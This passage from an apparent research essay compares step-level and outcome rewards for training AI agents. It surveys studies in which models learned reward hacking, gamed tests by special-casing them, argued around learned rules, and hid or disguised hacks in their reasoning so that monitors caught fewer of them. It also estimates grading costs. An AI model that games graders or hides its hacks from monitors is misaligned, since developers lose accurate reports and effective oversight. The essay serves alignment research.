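| A training prompt called it aligned behaviour | Jose and Stastny | The model still learned to hack | Misconduct was about as low as in models that never hacked |
| Synthetic documents described it as helpful to developers | Jose and Stastny | The model learned to hack sooner | Misconduct was higher than without the documents |
| A training prompt asked for hacks | Golechha and colleagues | – | Average misconduct was highest, but the differences were too uncertain to interpret |
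| A prompt strictly prohibited it, added midway through training | Yudelson and Ivanov | Hacking fell briefly, then recovered | Misconduct hardly changed |
| Training prompts ranged from requesting it to prohibiting it | Hu and colleagues | Prohibitions delayed and reduced it | Under prohibitions, the reasoning often hid or disguised the hacks |

The second row is surprising because the documents appeared to work. Models trained on them described hacking favourably, defended that view in debate and approved of their own hacks, yet still became more misaligned after learning to hack. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents could not override a link between hacking and bad conduct that the model had learned from its original training text. Documents that created a new link did work as intended. After training on documents in which reward hackers favour judging actions by their consequences,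 a model that then learned to hack more often gave answers that judged actions this way.

This also matters for measurements based on synthetic documents. Facts about which coding style a grader prefers are new to a model and don't contradict much, but a claim that graders reward honesty over passing tests may conflict with what the model learned over a long training run. The late o3 checkpoint still changed its behaviour sharply after reading that claim, so it had absorbed it well enough to act on it, at least in that task.

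Teaching a model good values first doesn't reliably prevent it from learning to hack. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, taught gpt-oss-20b a set of rules that included never gaming an evaluation, then trained it on hackable programming tasks, where it still learned to hack. But on written tasks unlike the training tasks, it hacked about half as often as a model given the hacking training without the rules. Other misconduct increased slightly, and extreme misconduct stayed near zero.

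During the same training, Khursheed and colleagues also rewarded the model for following its rules in conversations. These conversations made up about a quarter of each update, and some included questions about gaming a metric. Hacking on the programming tasks did not fall. The model learned to give good answers about gaming but did not apply them to its code.

A separate experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests. The model trained on the rules argued that they didn't apply before 92% of its harmful answers, compared with 34% for the model without this training. Models can therefore retain learned rules but argue around them, which at least leaves evidence in their reasoning. After the training on hackable tasks, though, automated monitors caught a smaller share of hacks from the models with rules, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where hacks were harder to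 detect.

### What this suggests about step graders

None of these experiments tested process rewards. OpenAI's o3 run was not designed to compare them with outcome rewards, and the two models from Redwood Research earned reward for accepted solutions, without any supervision of their steps. The results show that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking, but one could extrapolate from them either that step graders would reduce it or that they would increase it.

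Step graders could make the problem worse by giving a model more occasions to think about its grader. In the billing example, an agent with an outcome reward has one verdict to predict in 40 steps. A step grader adds 40 more, such as whether an edit looks well justified. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow with more reinforcement learning because predicting the grader is useful in almost any task. If they are right, frequent scores could teach a model to seek reward sooner.

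Better grading could also make it less useful for an agent to think about its grader, because when the grader rewards only good work, such thinking just slows the agent down. The large increase in this habit in gpt-oss-120b came from training that rewarded cheating, so removing that reward might have prevented it. But nobody trained a matching copy with a step grader, and removing the reward does not necessarily remove a habit the model already has.

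Whether gaming a grader leads to other misconduct may also depend on the kind of gaming. If it does so because the model associates gaming with bad conduct, tampering with tests should be more dangerous than padding a solution with easy steps, which few people would consider wrong. A step grader might then replace a form of gaming that leads to other misconduct with one that doesn't. But a model that learns to deceive a grader about every step could associate its behavior with dishonesty more strongly than a model that learns one trick to pass the tests. Both possibilities are untested.

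No published study appears to have measured which goals models pursue after training with process rewards, even since the o3 results came out in July 2026. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* comes closest, tracking the video-editing agents' rewards and working habits. After the researchers gradually removed the step reward, the agents reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than agents that kept receiving it. These habits evidently didn't depend on continued step rewards, but they may have persisted because they helped with the task, so they are weak evidence of what the agents were aiming for.

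The missing experiment could use the same method. Researchers would train two policies from the same starting model on the same tasks, one with outcome rewards and one with step rewards added. They would then give copies of both policies documents that set the developers' wishes against either the tests or the step grader. Compared with the policy trained on outcomes alone, the possible results would mean different things:

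| Gap in favour of the tests | Gap in favour of the step grader | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | No larger | Consistent with narrowing |
| Smaller | Larger | The policy has exchanged one proxy for another |
| Larger | Larger | Frequent grading has made the policy more reward-seeking in general |

The researchers would also need to compare two parties that don't grade anything, to check that one policy hadn't just absorbed the documents better. Even the first result wouldn't distinguish between some aims. An agent that wants only its current action reinforced, one of Redwood Research's "fitness-seekers", might respond to documents about the grader of that action and ignore documents about the final tests.

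## The cost of grading every step of an hours-long task

A policy trained on step rewards needs a score for every step of every attempt. People can score a ten-line mathematics solution in minutes, but agents now take on much longer work. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, found that public models succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. They estimate that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

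The 27 hours is a rough figure, because it is hard to measure how long people take on such tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that a systematic error in the human times could move METR's results by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applied to the 27 hours, that factor gives a range of 12 to 62 hours, and grading every step would be expensive anywhere in that range.

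### What 600 steps cost to grade

Suppose an agent takes 600 steps on such a task, an invented number that is four times the 150 turns *Maco-RL* at first allowed its agents. At two minutes a step, a person would need 20 hours to review one attempt, which is not much less than doing a 27-hour task. GRPO compares several attempts at the same task, and reviewing a group of eight would take 160 hours. Reviewing just one group for each task in a training set of 500 would take 80,000 hours, or about 40 years of full-time work.

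*We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and cost more than a million dollars. That is about $310 an hour, and at that rate, reviewing one group of eight attempts would cost about $50,000.

OpenAI's 800,000 human step labels would cover only about 1,300 attempts of 600 steps each. *The Horizon Gap* calls this kind of labelling a cost that "no agentic setting can pay per task".

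Monte Carlo step labels replace the reviewers with computation, but the computation grows with the square of the task's length. If every attempt takes 600 steps, each continuation from step 1 needs 599 more, each one from step 2 needs 598, and so on. With eight continuations from every step, the total is:

8 × (599 + 598 + … + 1 + 0) = 8 × 179,700 ≈ 1.44 million steps

| Steps in the attempt | Human review at two minutes a step | Extra steps for Monte Carlo labels | Multiple of the original run |
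|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.3 hours | 6,240 | 156 |
| 600 | 20 hours | 1.44 million | about 2,400 |
| 6,000 | 200 hours | 144 million | about 24,000 |

If the number of steps grew in proportion to task length, and task length doubled every 3.6 months, developers would move from the second row to the third in about a year.

The labels would also be very noisy. When the chance of success is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations has a standard error of about 18 percentage points. If an attempt's chance of success rises from 0 to 100% over 600 steps, the average step raises it by less than 0.2 percentage points, so eight continuations could reveal a disastrous step but not an ordinary good or bad one.

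Some steps can't be undone, so an agent can't try several continuations from the same point. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* gives the examples of sending an email and deleting a file. Developers can avoid this problem by using simulated environments that they can save and restore, as long as the task doesn't involve real people or outside services.

A language-model judge needs no continuations, but it has a lot to read. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the whole attempt is 1.2 million tokens long, a judge that starts from the beginning for every step would read about 360 million tokens. Scoring the steps in order during a single reading would avoid most of this. But *The Horizon Gap* describes agents running a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens, and a record that long may have to be summarized before a judge can take it in. The survey also cites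 evidence that compressing an agent's own record can erase safety rules it received at the start, because they don't come up again until the agent breaks them. A summary written for a judge could lose them in the same way.

A grader also has to be more accurate when tasks are longer. A grader that wrongly marks down 1% of good steps will mark down about six steps in a flawless 600-step attempt. If training uses the lowest step score as the reward, only about one flawless attempt in 400 will avoid a low reward.

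### Grading a random sample

The obvious way to save money is to grade fewer steps. In Karnofsky's version of process supervision, as Byrnes describes it, auditors examine only a small fraction of the steps that the AI proposes. If developers grade each step with probability p, they can make up for the missing scores by scaling up the rest:

reward for a step = score / p if someone grades it, and 0 otherwise

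If a reviewer grades each step with probability p, and the reward is score / p for graded steps and zero for the rest, a step's average reward is p × (score / p), which equals the score. With p at 5%, the reviewer grades about 30 of the 600 steps, which takes one hour instead of 20.

Grading each step with probability p, and dividing the score by p to compensate, raises the variance by (1 − p)/p times the square of the score, or 19 times the square when p is 5%. Suppose a bad step, such as collecting login details that the agent doesn't need, carries a penalty of 1 point. With sampling, the penalty is 20 points one time in 20 and zero otherwise. The average is still 1 point, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Training would need around 76 examples of the step to estimate its average penalty to within half a point.

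This correction works for sums and means but not for every aggregation rule. For example, the minimum of 30 sampled scores will usually miss the worst of 600 steps. GRPO can also undo the scaling. Suppose eight attempts all pass the tests, but one of them contains a bad step. If every step is graded, that attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. If a 5% sample happens to include the bad step, the penalty is 20 times larger, but so is the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so the advantage is still −2.65. The other 95% of the time, the sample misses the step and the advantage is 0. The average advantage is therefore −0.13, even though the average reward hasn't changed. A method that subtracts the group's mean without dividing by the standard deviation doesn't have this problem.

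Developers can grade different kinds of steps at different rates, such as 1% for reading files and 20% for editing code, as long as they divide each score by the rate for that kind of step. *The Horizon Gap* cites a finding that coding agents' trajectories show measurable signs of strain before they fail, which could help developers decide which steps to review. But an agent that games the tests without strain may show no such signs. The agent must also be unable to predict, before it takes a step, whether a reviewer will see it.

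Sampling steps does not change the grader's accuracy. If a reviewer is fooled by confident explanations, they will be fooled at the same rate when grading 30 steps as when grading 600, and the scaled-up rewards will reinforce those explanations just as much on average. Accuracy improves only if developers use the time saved for better reviews. The original 20 hours would allow 40 minutes for each of the 30 steps.

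### How much a grader has to know

Even 40 minutes may not be enough. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Byrnes imagines an AI that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask what tempering temperature its factory uses for steel. This may be exactly the right question, but an auditor would need a deep understanding of the design so far, metallurgy, and aerospace engineering to know that.

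The auditor also has to judge whether the question is useful, not just reasonable. An AI rewarded only for how its next step looks has no reason to prefer questions that help, so the auditor would have to pick out the one useful question from a thousand or a million similar-sounding ones. Byrnes expects a project graded this way to go worse than if the auditor had done it herself, unless she redoes a substantial part of the earlier work for each audit.

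That would remove most of the time saved by sampling. A random step in a 27-hour task has an average of 13.5 hours of work before it. If judging it meant redoing half of that work, the 30 sampled steps would take about 200 hours. It would take less time to review one attempt in 20 from beginning to end, because a reviewer who follows an attempt from the start learns the context once and can then judge every step. Attempts at the same task would also share much of their context. But the feedback would be even more uneven than with sampled steps, because 19 attempts in 20 would get no step rewards.

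METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a reason to expect the problem to be worse outside benchmarks. Its tasks are self-contained, and its human completion times are for someone with little or no background in the project, such as a new hire. Most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge or familiarity with existing code. An outside reviewer would have to acquire that background before judging even the first step.

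A grader who lacks the context will reward what looks useful. In another of Byrnes's examples, an AI says it is unsure about the rules on laser safety and asks to buy the official standard for $225. The auditor can't tell whether the AI is unsure, so training rewards requests that sound as if they would settle a doubt, even when the AI has none. The video-editing agents that kept gathering evidence while their outcome reward fell may also have learned to do what looks useful.

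Byrnes's argument is about an AI that gets its reward only from audits. It is weaker when developers add step scores to an outcome reward, as many do. If the airplane also has to pass a final test, the AI has a separate reason to ask questions that help. The grader then needs only to recognize harmful, dishonest or wasteful steps, not to find the best one among a million. However, the AI can again earn reward by gaming the final test.

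A more general reply is that checking work is often easier than doing it. An agent might need hours to find the three lines that produce the wrong due dates, but a reviewer who sees those lines can confirm the fault in minutes. Graders can run the code, as Qiu and colleagues' PRM runs its own checks, and use other AI models to help. Byrnes accepts that thorough, AI-assisted audits would make graders less likely to reject good steps they don't understand, but he doubts that such audits would solve the problem completely.

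How much easier checking is depends on what is being checked. *The Horizon Gap* cites a manual inspection of successful repairs on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs. In 31% of them, the repair passed only because the tests were too weak, and in a further 33% the bug report or its comments already contained the solution. Inspectors could recognize these problems afterwards, which supports the reply that checking is easier. But all of these repairs had passed the tests, which are the easiest check to run.

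AI help with grading is less dependable when checking requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in a METR test. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Yet graders most need help with these kinds of tasks. Yang and colleagues note that human evaluation costs more as reasoning gets longer, and that people may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty.

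Developers can reserve their most expensive graders for the steps that need them. *The Horizon Gap* describes a medical system with tiers of AI agents modelled on nurses, physicians and specialists, where the lower tiers absorbed up to 24% of individual agents' errors. It also cites a study in which three different monitors for AI agents outperformed three copies of the same monitor by a factor of 2.4, using the same amount of computation. Adding a second kind of grader may therefore be a better use of money than running the first one more often.

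### How large a step should be

Two minutes per step is realistic only if each step is small, such as a single tool call. But a grader who judges small steps one at a time can miss the plan that connects them. In the billing program, an agent might read the list of test customers, create a table of date exceptions, and make the date function check the table. Each step is normal in a billing program, even though together they special-case the tests.

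*The Horizon Gap* describes an experiment that suggests how much a step-by-step check can miss. Researchers trained models on agent trajectories that included adversarial actions, and the models became more misaligned. This still happened when the researchers first removed every adversarial action, so whatever the models picked up must have been spread across steps that looked acceptable. The models learned by imitation, however, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning on step scores.

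Grading larger steps lets a reviewer see the agent's plan. If developers divide the 600 steps into 30 groups of 20 and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each group, the review takes 7.5 hours, and the reviewer can see that the exceptions cover only the test customers. But one score now applies to 20 actions, so training reinforces the bad ones along with the good ones. A group is also harder to judge, because it may contain a sound diagnosis followed by a careless repair. And a large step can contain a whole hack, which would remove the protection that MONA gets from a short horizon.

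Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Solving the Granularity Mismatch*, train agents on single actions, groups of actions and whole attempts together. In one of their examples, an agent fetches an apple from a fridge, and walking to the fridge, opening it and taking the apple are valuable only in combination. They tried several ways to divide an attempt into groups, including splitting it into equal parts, splitting it wherever the model became uncertain about its next action, and having a language model identify sub-tasks.

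For each group of actions in an expert's attempt, a fixed model writes an alternative of the same length, and the agent is trained to prefer the expert's version. Monte Carlo continuations from the end of each group are used to estimate how much better the expert's version is. Training starts with short groups and large differences, then moves to harder cases. This combination outperformed earlier methods on three agent benchmarks.

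Grouping steps greatly reduces the computation needed for Monte Carlo labels. Running eight continuations from the end of each of the 30 groups would take 69,600 steps, or 116 times the original run instead of 2,400 times. If developers keep to 30 groups as tasks get longer, the multiple stays at 116, but each group covers more work. The labels also become more informative because the average group raises the chance of success by 3.3 percentage points, compared with less than 0.2 for the average step, though 3.3 points is still small compared with the noise from eight continuations.

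### Cheaper scores and where they come from

Other methods use neither human reviewers nor Monte Carlo continuations. Only some of them can produce scores that disagree with the outcome check, which is necessary for catching an agent that games that check.

*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* proposes a score called Progress Advantage. Like Yuan and colleagues' PRM, it compares two models' probabilities for each step, but both models already exist. They are the agent after reinforcement learning and an earlier version of it. Developers need only these probabilities, not labels. The paper proves that if training has reached the optimum, the score equals the step's advantage under the training objective, even when the environment responds unpredictably. Across five benchmarks and four model families, the score generally outperformed specially trained reward models at tasks such as choosing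 among attempts and predicting failure. The paper uses the scores to judge finished attempts, not as rewards for further training.

The score can't correct a faulty reward, because it measures the difference between two models, and training on that reward created the difference. Suppose reinforcement learning on the billing program's tests raised the probability of special-casing from 1% to 20%, and of looking for the real fault from 5% to 10%. With the scaling constant at 1, special-casing scores 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20) and looking for the real fault scores 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2). Using these scores as rewards would push the agent further toward special-casing.

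*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write a list of conditions for each type of task before training starts. The conditions describe useful information that an action might reveal, parts of the task that it might complete, and invalid actions. During training, the method compares the environment's response to each action with the list, without calling a judge. This gives the agent something to learn from when it fails. In an early sample, 96.5% of a small model's attempts failed, but human annotators and a language model found useful signals in 72.2% of the actions in those attempts.

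An action earns some reward each time it meets a condition, and more the first time. Suppose five conditions for completing parts of the task share a budget of 1 point. With the weights used in the main experiments, an action earns 0.2 the first time it meets one of them and 0.04 each time after that, so 25 repetitions would earn as much as meeting all five once. Dropping the reward for repetition isn't an easy fix, because it lowered success on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, from 92.0% to 88.3%.

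The full method did much better there than GRPO with outcome rewards alone, which reached 77.9%, but it beat the best competing method by only 0.3 points. On a simulated shopping site, it beat the best competing method by 2.9 points.

The list of conditions doesn't come from the outcome check, so it could penalize an agent that games the check, but only if the model that wrote the list included a condition the agent fails. An agent that special-cases the billing tests would satisfy "reproduces the wrong date", "edits the date function" and "runs the tests". It would fail "gives the right date for customers outside the tests", if the list included that condition and the environment could show whether it was met. A good approach that the list doesn't cover would earn nothing from it.

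Grading only at milestones requires fewer checks. A 600-step attempt with ten milestones needs ten verdicts, few enough that developers could have people or careful tests provide them. Writing the milestones from the task's requirements, without looking at which attempts passed, can also avoid rewarding shortcuts that Zheng and colleagues' method might reward. However, milestone verdicts give little information about what the agent did between milestones.

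| Source of step scores | Cost for one 600-step attempt | What it gives up | Can it disagree with the outcome check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo labels for every step | 1.44 million extra steps | Precision, unless developers run far more continuations | No |
| People reviewing a random 5% | One hour or more | Steady feedback, since most bad steps go unseen | Yes, if reviewers don't rely on the test results |
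| Progress Advantage | Two models process the attempt | Any judgement beyond the earlier training | No |
| Conditions written in advance, as in *TRCA* | Automatic comparison with a list | Whatever the writer didn't foresee | Partly |
| Groups of actions, as in Gao and colleagues' method | 69,600 extra steps with 30 groups | Which action in a group mattered | Only through the expert examples |
| Milestones | One check for each milestone | The work between milestones | Only if they don't come from attempts that passed |

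Most research on long tasks appears to avoid the expense of grading every step. Of the training papers collected in *The Horizon Gap*, 130 concern reinforcement learning and 37 concern step-level supervision. The survey argues that this is because dividing up an existing reward takes less work than designing a new one. It adds that nearly all recent work on process rewards tries to get step scores without having people label each step.

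The survey also suggests that benchmarks may share the graders' mistakes. Researchers increasingly evaluate agents on intermediate progress, and their ideas about what counts as progress overlap with those built into PRMs. If both count a confident diagnosis as progress, an agent that learns to write confident diagnoses will seem to improve in both training and evaluation. The survey calls this *correlated measurement bias* and presents it as a hypothesis. To test it, researchers would have to build step scores on deliberately different assumptions and compare them, which none of the 1,547 papers in the survey had done.

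Human review is more practical for checking automatic scores than for training. Reviewing 30 random steps from each of 100 attempts would take 100 hours at two minutes a step. Those 3,000 steps would be too few to train a policy on, but they could show whether the share of bad steps had fallen as much as the automatic scores suggested.
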